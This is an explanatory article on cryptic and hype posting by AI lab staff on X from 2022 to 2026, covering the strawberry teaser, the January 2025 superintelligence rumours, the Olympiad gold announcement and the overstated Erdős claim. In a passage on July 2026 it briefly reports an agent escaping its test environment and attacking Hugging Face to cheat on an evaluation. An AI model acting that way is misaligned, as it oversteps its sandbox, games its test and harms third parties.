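# Hype posting and cryptic hints by AI lab employees on X

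## What vagueposting is and how it took hold, 2022 to 2024

Many people who build artificial intelligence also post about it on X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023. This is most common at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but employees also do it to some degree at other frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They post from their own accounts, not company ones, and the posts tend to be personal, jokey and hard to interpret. Outsiders comb them for clues because the labs keep unreleased work secret.

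Vagueposting means hinting at something important in a post without saying what it is. The word comes from general internet slang, where it covers any post that leaves out the context a reader needs, whether to bait replies or through carelessness. Hype posting means raising expectations of a product or capability beyond the evidence that comes with it. Either can occur without the other, as when a clearly worded post promises more than its evidence supports. In January 2025, after a round of hints and rumours about superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and, Fortune (2025) reported, told fans to cut their expectations by "100x".

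People use these words for at least four kinds of post. A product teaser hints at something the company may soon release. In August 2024, for example, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries a few weeks after the press had reported on an OpenAI project codenamed Strawberry. A cryptic capability hint suggests that a model can do something remarkable, without naming the model or giving evidence. A famous early example came in February 2022, when Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", though consciousness is not strictly a capability. A plain personal claim states the author's view directly. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system able to do the intellectual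 tasks that people can do, and explained what he meant by it. The fourth kind is a joke that readers take as news, such as Altman's remark on Reddit in September 2023 that AGI had been achieved "internally". These categories are rough because often only the author knows how a post was meant, and the strawberry photograph may also have been a joke.

### Why it happens on X

AI researchers were an influential part of Twitter long before Elon Musk bought it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*. Musk closed the purchase a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The race that followed began among people who already knew one another from the site. In *roon's Heroic Duty*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon remembers the pandemic as the site's high point, with "smart people cooped up indoors"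 and short of conversation.

The people who make AI news argue about new models, papers and hires on X as they happen, even though Meta's rival service Threads has a larger audience. In January 2026 Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users to X's 125 million, according to Axios. A single post on X can still spread widely. The researcher Andrej Karpathy named the trend of "vibe coding" in one in 2025. The drawback is that a lab employee who teases a friend at another lab is addressing reporters, investors and fans in the same post.

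### From "slightly conscious" to the strawberries

Sutskever posted on 9 February 2022, as Futurism confirms, that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He did not define consciousness or say which networks he meant. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, replied "Nope" and argued that consciousness would need a large-scale architecture that no current network had. The Turing Award winner Judea Pearl agreed with him, as Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* reported. Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* quotes the technology critic Jürgen Geuter, who suspected the claim was "just a sales pitch" for a startup that runs simple statistics. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, also quoted there, complained that after every such remark it takes months to return the conversation to realistic threats and opportunities.

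Sutskever had defenders, among them the MIT computer scientist Tamay Besiroglu. Altman defended him too, but added that he did not expect GPT-3, or even GPT-4, to be conscious "in any way we use the word", according to Last Week in AI's *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"*. Outsiders could learn more from that reply than from Sutskever's tweet, because the head of OpenAI was rejecting the idea that the tweet hinted at a conscious GPT-4, thirteen months before the model came out.

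The newsletter's editors also looked through Sutskever's older tweets and found scattered thoughts, not serious proclamations, which counts against Geuter's theory of a sales pitch. They objected to the tweet's effect on the public. A headline such as "OpenAI Chief Scientist Says Advanced AI May Already be Conscious" keeps the "may" but drops the "slightly", so one sentence of speculation by a famous man leaves readers with no background believing something that few experts believed. The editors asked prominent researchers to tweet responsibly. Sutskever's follow-up tweet, "Ego is (mostly) the enemy", is a good example of vagueposting.

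On 18 September 2023 the person behind Jimmy Apples, a leaker account (one outside the labs that publishes rumours or findings about unreleased models), tweeted "AGI has been achieved internally". Most people did not believe it. Some gave it a little credence because the same account had earlier predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned Gobi, an unreleased model, months before the news site The Information did, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. One reader who investigated, Radlib4, concluded in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* that Jimmy Apples was "a credible insider". The account's track record was a poor reason to believe the tweet, because someone who hears about launch dates and codenames may not be able to judge whether a system amounts to AGI.

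About a week later, Altman wrote the same five words in a comment on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about the point at which machine intelligence might overtake human intelligence. He soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment", as DailyAI reported. Will Depue, an OpenAI researcher, joined in with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Samaa TV treated Altman's comment as a real announcement, writing that he had "confidently stated" it, though its story also included his edit.

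The two posts come close to an experiment, since the wording was identical and the speaker changed, although the venue changed too. The sentence never spread far when a pseudonymous leaker posted it. When the chief executive posted it, readers reacted with annoyance, worry and, in some cases, ecstasy before anyone had seen any evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge inferred that outsiders cannot test such a claim, so if Altman ever made it in earnest, people would have to decide whether to believe it largely on his authority.

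In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI model called Q*, which some staff thought could be a breakthrough towards AGI. In July 2024, it reported on an OpenAI project codenamed Strawberry, meant to let models plan ahead and carry out research on the internet by themselves. On 7 August 2024, Altman posted a picture of strawberries growing in planters, with the caption "i love summer in the garden". His followers took it as a hint about the project. VentureBeat quoted the person running one rumour account, who asked, "What other clues do we need?"

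There were other clues. An unidentified model named "anonymous-chatbot" had just appeared on the LMSYS arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and an earlier mystery model, "gpt2-chatbot", had appeared there shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The speculation therefore had some basis, though none of it came from the photograph. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-5 Upgrade May Be Close* acknowledged that OpenAI had never confirmed Strawberry and that Altman, who must have known about the guessing, might simply have been trolling.

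Within hours, somebody posting under a row of strawberry emojis wrote about "Level 2", the stage on OpenAI's five-level scale towards AGI at which models can reason, and Altman engaged with the post. DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* identifies the account as iruletheworldmo and calls it a kind of meme or satire account. The account then flooded X with hints of a major release. Some followers suspected an OpenAI insider. In Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the "Strawberry" Mystery*, the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, guessed that an AI was doing most of the posting. Marie Haynes has described getting drawn in and running the account's strawberry pictures through a tool that finds hidden messages, before deciding she had work to do. Business Insider compared the scene to pop fandoms, whose members had used the same methods to produce a rumour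 that Beyoncé would perform at the Democratic convention.

The person behind the leaker account said GPT-5 would be released on 15 August, but it wasn't. That September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that the press identified as Strawberry. GPT-5 came out a year after the photograph. People who took the photograph to mean that something was coming were right, but those who relied on the leaker had the wrong name and date.

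When the full version of o1 came out in December 2024, Kazemi made his claim openly instead of hinting. "We have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1," he wrote on X, as his own opinion. He added that OpenAI did not have something "better than any human at any task", but did have something "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, objected that this convenient and unconventional definition counts the breadth of what a model attempts even where the results are dubious. It is also looser than OpenAI's own definition, which requires autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. Still, with Kazemi's caveat, outsiders could argue about the claim on public evidence, because they could use o1 themselves. The term also mattered financially, as news had just broken about the place of AGI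 in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

By late 2024 vagueposting was familiar enough to parody. On 3 December, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, posted a satirical list of how each company communicates, which Language Log's *More AI satire* (2024) reprinted in full. OpenAI's entry was "underspecific hype-y 'big tings coming!!'" with a plea to like and subscribe. Google's was "corporate vagueness" about a product available to 14 users. In the list, DeepMind had simulated a rat's brain that could solve 4D chess and was not sure why, and Anthropic was very worried because its model had spelled out "doom" when asked to. Only the OpenAI entry describes hype posting, and Krier evidently expected readers to recognise it as OpenAI's style rather than the whole industry's, although official accounts later posted riddles too.

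### roon

The best-known staff account of these years is @tszzl, run by a member of OpenAI's technical staff who goes by roon. He posts behind a cartoon avatar and had an audience in the hundreds of thousands by March 2024, judging by an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Read the Roon*. He was already known on the site before the AI boom for "wordcel" and "shape rotator", his late-2021 labels for people with verbal gifts and people with spatial or mathematical ones. Since then he has written about AGI timelines, extinction risk, duty, spirituality and love, in posts that range from careful argument to gibberish. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman what made roon special, and Altman called him "a very lateral thinker" who is "great at phrasing observations".

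On the podcast, roon described his "quest" as documenting the San Francisco AI scene and perhaps nudging the world in a slightly better direction. He felt nobody was covering the scene in language that matched the scale of its ambition. At first, he said, he posted not out of a sense of duty but because "it was just fun." Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said roon is careful to say that he does not speak for OpenAI, but Labenz still found the conversation revealing about the company's staff.

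Some followers suspect that roon's nonsensical tweets contain coded information, but they have found little evidence of it. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the question *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info* resolved to "no". This means only that nobody convinced the question's creator otherwise. The creator also remarked that roon had "definitely communicated insider information" in tweets that made sense. roon wrote that people will always think his vague tweets are about AGI "but they're about love". He also wrote that he would not tweet secrets and that he deletes posts when "miscommunication risk is high".

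Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI and takes the danger of human extinction seriously, published *Read the Roon* on 5 March 2024. He treats roon as one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on whether and how to build AGI, someone who engages with the questions instead of denying them. He was responding to a post in which roon wrote that almost nothing needed to change course for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about timelines was "idle anxiety". Roon then added that he, half his colleagues and Altman could drop dead "and AGI would still happen".

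The replies were fierce. One critic answered that fewer than 200 people at the frontier were irreplaceable and that any of them could shift the timeline. Campaigners at PauseAI pointed to the work's dependence on highly paid engineers and an intricate hardware supply chain. Tolga Bilge concluded that if OpenAI's staff had no control over the pace, governments should step in. A commenter under Mowshowitz's piece pointed out that much of the meaning depended on the word "half". roon might have meant that a competitor would build AGI if OpenAI dropped out, or that OpenAI was already so close that the surviving half would build it. It is unclear from the sentence which he meant, and the two readings have very different implications for OpenAI.

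Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, accused roon of surrendering his agency and calling it spirituality. roon replied that Leahy was obviously not powerless and should do what he could for his cause; the advice was for the majority, who have no insight into whether AGI will bring ruin and gain nothing by fretting. Mowshowitz accepted that much. What he rejected was the broader message that nobody can affect the outcome, and he was right to separate the two, because roon's first posts had carried both. ("If I don't feel any control everyone else certainly shouldn't," he had written.)

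In defending himself, roon also gave readers information that no company page offered. He said he had gone to OpenAI's leadership more than once when a deployment worried him, and "in each case I was wrong to worry". He also said that after the crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back, he had reminded people that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, was vital. Mowshowitz was glad roon had done this but found it scary that anyone had needed to. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these statements, and one employee's satisfaction with his bosses is weak evidence that they handled his worries well.

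roon filled in his views on risk on the podcast. He would "obviously" sign the well-known statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Pressed for a probability that AI destroys nearly everything of value, he said it was likely below 1% but not zero, having warned that he would regret any number within a week. Labenz thought the low figure poorly supported. As he saw it, it rested on models absorbing human values from their training data, on competing AI systems keeping one another in check, and above all on "the good guys" getting there first.

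Liron Shapira, who hosted the original interview, also brought up the quarrel with Leahy. roon had seemed to concede it in March, when he posted "He kinda cooked my ass". roon said that he did not necessarily stand by everything he had written in the thread, and that he was "partly being theatric" in the March post.

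## The superintelligence hints of January 2025 and what such hints can tell

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its o1 model, on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before the release, staff had access to o3 while outsiders had only its test scores, so people read staff posts more closely than usual.

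In December, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", TIME reported. Then, on 3 January, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". (VentureBeat (2025) gives that date; Windows Central shows the post under 4 January, probably because of time zones.) Taken literally, the post meant that OpenAI now had a method for creating superintelligence. McAleer didn't describe the method, and having one is still far from having built superintelligence.

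On 4 January Altman posted what he called a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." Minutes later he explained that it was about either the simulation hypothesis, the idea that people live inside a computer simulation, or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in an AI takeoff happens. He liked that it worked in other ways too, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025). If he meant the takeoff, he probably wasn't hinting that the moment had come, since he was saying that nobody can tell when it does.

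The next day Altman wrote much more plainly on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim at superintelligence. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted a long thread the same day about how AI would upset politics, markets and even people's emotional dependence on one another. The thread was more an argument about society than a hint about a model. McKay Wrigley, who runs a training company, summed up the excited reaction as "AGI timelines are out. ASI timelines are in" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The critic Ed Zitron told journalists, with an expletive, to stop printing everything Altman says as if it were true.

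### How the rumour grew

None of these employees had said that AGI already existed. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the Alignment Forum, went back through the posts and traced that claim to a few anonymous accounts, chiefly "Satoshi" and "Riley Coyote", with the strawberry account from the previous summer joining in. The people behind these accounts never proved that they worked at OpenAI. They mostly just began posting as though everyone knew they did. "Satoshi" said he could leak freely because he was blackmailing the company's management.

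The anonymous posters first claimed that a model had finished training and frightened the researchers. It had supposedly reached "Level 4: Innovators", two stages above reasoning on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI then revealed GPT-4b micro, a specialised biology model that designs proteins for turning ordinary cells into stem cells, and the posters began to say that the secret breakthrough was also in health and longevity, only broader. Axios reported that several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress", and that Altman would brief the government. By the end the posters were promising superintelligence in "weeks, not years". To someone who started following them late, their predictions would have seemed to come true, but as far as Ruthenis could tell, the posters had added the matching details after the news came out.

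Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #100* (2025) that officials had a more ordinary reason to want a briefing, since a new administration had just taken office and o3 was about to come out.

The only OpenAI employee Ruthenis found posting under a real name in this second round was Noam Brown, a leading researcher on the company's reasoning models, and he was trying to stop it. On Friday 17 January he complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media". He wrote that there were good reasons for optimism, but that plenty of research problems remained unsolved and OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this as a direct challenge to McAleer. It may have been, but the anonymous posters were making far bigger claims than McAleer had.

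On Monday 20 January, Altman asked fans to cut their expectations "100x" and wrote that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". This was probably the most useful post of the month, because anyone could check the claim about deployment within weeks, and a chief executive who only wanted excitement had little reason to deny having built AGI.

Altman's correction also annoyed people who had been enjoying the speculation. Chubby, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, called it a "blatant insult" to blame the community for the hype. Chubby wrote that Altman had posted the strawberries and had just posted a "haiku" about the singularity, while his employees discussed superintelligence in front of millions. In *AI #101*, Mowshowitz did not object to the correction but thought that the need for it showed the problem Chubby was describing. That seems right about the early January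 posts, since Altman had taught his followers to look for a secret model, even though he did not invent this one.

### Marketing or mood

Many critics saw the posts as marketing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in its account of the November 2023 crisis that OpenAI's employees held an unusual form of equity that stood to be worth millions of dollars. Employees with such equity gain if investors think the company is close to a major breakthrough. In December 2024, AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* had already urged journalists to stop deferring to industry insiders, whose predictions had a poor record. It gave the example of self-driving cars, which industry leaders had been too optimistic about for most of a decade. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the essay's point that insiders can profit from what they tell the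 public, and that they have made self-serving statements before.

This is a good reason to discount what insiders say, but it can't show why a particular person posted a particular joke. Brown presumably had the same kind of stake as McAleer, yet he used his account to lower expectations. A person can also own shares in a company because they believe in it, in which case that belief explains both the shares and the excitement.

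Ruthenis was "slightly inclined" to believe that OpenAI had orchestrated the whole episode, though nobody produced evidence of a plan. He repeated a suggestion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that false alarms would help the company by keeping its supporters excited and by training sceptics to ignore a real one. But Ruthenis also saw a problem with this theory, since a company about to build machines that could replace much of the workforce would hardly need such childish tricks. He left open the simpler possibility that AI now had its own version of the people who talk up worthless cryptocurrencies.

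The other reading came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has followed AI progress for years. Gwern had been critical of OpenAI, asking in earlier notes how things would look if the company "had started rotting from the head". But in mid-January he wrote a forum comment to explain why OpenAI's people were "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, says the comment helped fuel the rumour.

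Gwern thought the staff had been watching a loop in which each model helps train the next. A reasoning model makes many attempts at a hard problem, and some succeed. Researchers can remove the dead ends from a successful attempt and train the next model on what remains. The new model is then better from the start and can solve harder problems, and its solutions become the next batch of training data. In Gwern's view, much of o1's value lay in producing o3, and serving customers was almost secondary. Anyone who had seen the improvement from GPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot model that began the process, to o3 might well conclude that it would continue until a later model could do AI research by itself. Gwern compared it to watching the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, go "up… and up… and up".

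As readers passed Gwern's comment around, they turned it into a claim that OpenAI was close to superintelligence. Ruthenis pointed out that Gwern had claimed only that the staff might *feel* close to it. Gwern added a note that he did not think OpenAI had AGI or was about to get it, and that he was trying to work out what its people believed. He also offered a less dramatic alternative, in which the new training method gives one surprising jump on benchmarks and progress then returns to normal. Another reader raised a technical doubt about the loop. A computer can check a sum or run code, but it is much less clear how the model would learn whether its summary of a book was good.

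Gwern also named the people whose mood he meant, including Altman, roon, Brown and Sutskever. He cited private conversations as well, and expressly excluded "Satoshi", "Riley Coyote" and the strawberry account. This answers the objection that impostors had fooled him, but the sample is still strange. It included Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the previous May; Miles Brundage, who had left in October; Will Bryk, who ran a search company; and Jimmy Apples, the leaker account behind the 2023 AGI rumour. Brown, who was supposedly euphoric, was complaining about hype within days.

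A remark in Gwern's own footnotes is a bigger problem for his reading. He observed that Anthropic's staff were saying little, but that they had always had better "message discipline" than OpenAI's. If two labs can make similar progress while one posts riddles and the other keeps quiet, the number of riddles partly reflects office culture. A *change* in one lab's mood would be better evidence. Gwern's word "suddenly" implies such a change, but he offered no count of posts before and after.

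Others found the posts too thin to interpret. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought it odd that the leading lab reported progress on a potentially dangerous technology through "vague and oracular X posts". Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for long experiments with language models, was ignoring them. Janus argued that people who had encountered something unprecedented would let slip some strange detail about it, whereas OpenAI's staff wrote things like "OAI is so back". Janus said this made it seem as if nothing was happening, but cautioned that it did not show that nothing was.

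### What a hint is worth in numbers

Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough this month. If it has, the chance that somebody on the staff posts something cryptic is 90%. If it hasn't, the chance is still 60%, because people also post cryptically about product launches, office jokes and love. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of a breakthrough once a cryptic post has appeared:

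$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 14\%$$

So the post raises a reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. The increase is small because ordinary months usually produce such posts too, even though breakthroughs nearly always do. A month without any cryptic posts would be more informative, since with the same numbers it would lower the estimate to just under 3%.

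Now suppose an employee makes a specific claim, such as that an unreleased model has solved a named problem. Suppose also that this happens 50% of the time when there is a breakthrough and 5% of the time when there isn't. The same calculation raises the reader's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to about 53%. The specific claim is less likely than the cryptic post to appear when there is a real breakthrough, but it is much better evidence because it is ten times as likely with a breakthrough as without one, while the cryptic post is only one and a half times as likely.

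The 5% depends on how hard it is to make such a claim falsely or misleadingly, and a dispute over o3 that same January showed that precise numbers can mislead too. OpenAI had announced that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, said he saw little reason to trust the company's communications, especially its "tweets from various employees". Nat McAleese of OpenAI posted in reply that the team had downloaded the problems long after freezing o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model. Mowshowitz accepted this as settling the matter for o3. Outsiders still had to take McAleese's word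 for it, but he had described a sequence of events that a colleague or a document could contradict, while McAleer's joke about superintelligence had claimed almost nothing that anyone could contradict.

The size of the staff matters too. If 100 employees post, and each independently has a 2% chance of writing something excited in a week when nothing has happened, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone looking for an excited employee will therefore find one in most uneventful weeks, and readers can learn almost nothing about the other 99 from a screenshot of that one post.

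Under the same model, eight or more excited posts in a week would support Gwern's view. A quiet week averages two, and only about one quiet week in a thousand would have eight or more. That many would be striking if employees had posted independently, but OpenAI's employees read one another's posts, share the same launches and copy one another's jokes, so a single joke might have prompted the other seven posts.

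### What came afterwards

OpenAI did not deploy AGI in February 2025, so the rumour about a secret model proved wrong by its own deadline and Altman's correction held up. When o3 came out in April, people could compare it with the excitement in January. Mowshowitz discussed the model with Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, which considered why AI could now meaningfully speed up science but still couldn't reliably order a meal from DoorDash. o3 was a real advance, but it fell some way short of what the January posters had promised.

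Wiblin (2026) recalls that belief in short timelines to AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025, after o1 and o3, but that in the second half of the year forecasts became longer than they had been before reasoning models appeared. Altman did not follow these shifts. He had written in June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon", and Kahn (2025) reported that people argued over the claim on social media. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* gives the line a more concrete reading by connecting it with Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier.

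Capabilities rose steeply in 2026. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said on a podcast that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed because the agent had been pursuing a task people gave it, had set no goals of its own, and had not stopped OpenAI from shutting it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also believes that the singularity is in its early stages, but he defines the term as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. His evidence, which is informative even to readers who reject that definition, was an AI system's proof of the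 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the power of quantum computers. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof.

These later advances are evidence that OpenAI's staff were excited about something real. Reasoning models kept improving, and anyone who dismissed the January mood as only salesmanship would have been poorly prepared for the following two years. The advances are weaker evidence about why people posted, because someone marketing a good product is also excited and turns out to be right. They also don't make the hints a reliable guide to timing, since a reader who took "near the singularity" as news about January 2025 was wrong, regardless of what happened eighteen months later.

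Most of what Gwern thought the staff had seen was also public by then. GPT-4o and o1 were on sale, and OpenAI had published o3's scores on 20 December. The staff's mood could add information only about whatever came after o3, which Gwern referred to as "and wherever it is now!" The named employees gave no details about that. An outsider who ignored every post and studied the jump from o1 to o3 would have seen most of the evidence for rapid progress and been less likely to believe "Satoshi".

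## Staff accounts as a channel for company claims, July 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI's staff also read what outsiders post on X, according to Calvin French-Owen, who was on the company's technical staff from May 2024 to June 2025. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 blog post that Willison (2025) called "absolutely crammed with detail", he wrote that when a tweet about OpenAI goes viral, "chances are good someone will read about it and consider it". A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* concluded that viral trends seem to have a big influence on future products, but French-Owen's word "consider" doesn't support a claim that strong.

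The journalist John Herrman thought the whole industry had this dependence. His essay *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026) begins with a memo in which Altman told employees, "I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". Herrman wrote that those vibes "are made up of a bunch of tweets" and that they form on X before they reach everyone else, including the investors whose money was supporting the American economy. He offered no measurements, and the memo was about Google's recent progress more than about anyone's posts. Still, an industry that gets its news from X has an obvious reason to announce things there. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers twice used their own accounts to announce a mathematical achievement. The first claim mostly held up, but the second was discredited almost immediately.

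### The Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 a gold medal required at least 35 points out of 42, and 67 of the 630 contestants won one. Google DeepMind had reached silver level the year before with specialised systems that needed up to three days for some problems.

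On Saturday 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved the first five problems and gave no answer to the sixth. Wei explained why the result mattered, thanked colleagues and linked to the proofs. He also said that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that OpenAI would not release anything this good at mathematics for several months. The thread contained roughly what a company puts in a press release, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) accordingly reported it as OpenAI's results, alongside a post in which Altman put the wait at "many months".

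Wei's thread was much more specific than vagueposting. Outsiders could read the proofs, and he explained that three former medallists had graded each one independently and settled on a score only when they all agreed. Noam Brown, who worked on the project, later said on Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team had considered having ChatGPT tidy up the proofs, but posted the originals "for full transparency". (Wei called their style "a little atrocious".) Brown also admitted that he could not grade the proofs himself, so he, like his readers, relied on graders OpenAI had hired.

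Readers had no way to check the conditions. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, pointed out that a team's score can change dramatically if its leader rewrites the questions, lets the students work together, submits only the best of several attempts or quietly withdraws the team if it is doing badly. He would not comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing power the models used and whether people had helped. This applied to Google too. Google DeepMind (2025) announced two days after Wei's thread that the IMO's coordinators had graded and certified its answers, but this did not establish how the model had arrived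 at them.

There was also some doubt about what a gold medal meant. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz put more weight on OpenAI's statement that it had used general techniques, with nothing built specially for the Olympiad. That was the bigger news if true, but outsiders had only the researchers' word for it.

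The timing of the announcement caused a much bigger dispute. Google and some other developers had arranged for the IMO to assess their models, and the organisers had asked them to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI had no such arrangement. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, accused it of announcing before the closing ceremony, against the organisers' direct request, because it wanted "hype and clout" more than for the students to have their moment. The forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* records this first version of the charge and a remark from one of the contest's coordinators that the jury generally found OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate".

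Brown replied that OpenAI had posted at about 1 a.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. in Queensland), after the award ceremony ended. He said that he had spoken to one IMO board member, who asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over, and that "at no point did anyone request that we announce later than that". Willison reproduces the reply in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Brown added that the IMO had invited OpenAI two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, the proof-checking language, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that his team had waited to announce because it respected the board's "original request" to let independent experts verify the results and the students receive their acclaim.

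These accounts are compatible. The organisers could have agreed on a date of 28 July with the labs that cooperated, while a board member who knew OpenAI was outside the arrangement asked only for a few hours' delay. Samin's first version was probably wrong about the ceremony and the direct request. His later version is harder to rebut. In it, he quoted someone involved who thought that OpenAI could have joined the arrangement by getting in touch, and so had ended up choosing, "by default or otherwise", not to learn the ground rules. Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI had broken no promise but had still failed to honour the competition properly seems about right.

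Google accepted outside grading, published second and got less attention for the same score. One commentator on X had heard that Google was waiting for its marketing department to approve a tweet, and wrote, "Miss the moment, lose the narrative". Willison repeated the rumour as unconfirmed and corrected it after Hassabis explained the delay.

### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, though someone may have published one decades ago.

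In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems. He wrote that it had identified ten that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that they had all been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil's post replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". The word "found" made this slip easier, since it can mean either working out a solution or locating an existing one.

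Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he was unaware of. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reported that Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke. Hassabis had already called it "embarrassing". The Decoder was less willing to accept that this was entirely a misunderstanding, since other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim and one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what the model had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

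A month later Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper from OpenAI. For every problem marked open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. Problem 1043, one of the ten solved, comes from a 1958 paper and was solved in print in 1961, so it had been open for about three years, not decades.

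The search itself was impressive. Problem 339 appears in a 100-page paper that poses many other problems and has about 700 citations, so a person would have to work out which citing papers were relevant. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt, from a screenshot. In another case, the solution was hidden inside a more general theorem. The model also contributed a new idea that, together with suggestions from people on Bloom's site, settled problem 848. An accurate post in October would have been good publicity for GPT-5.

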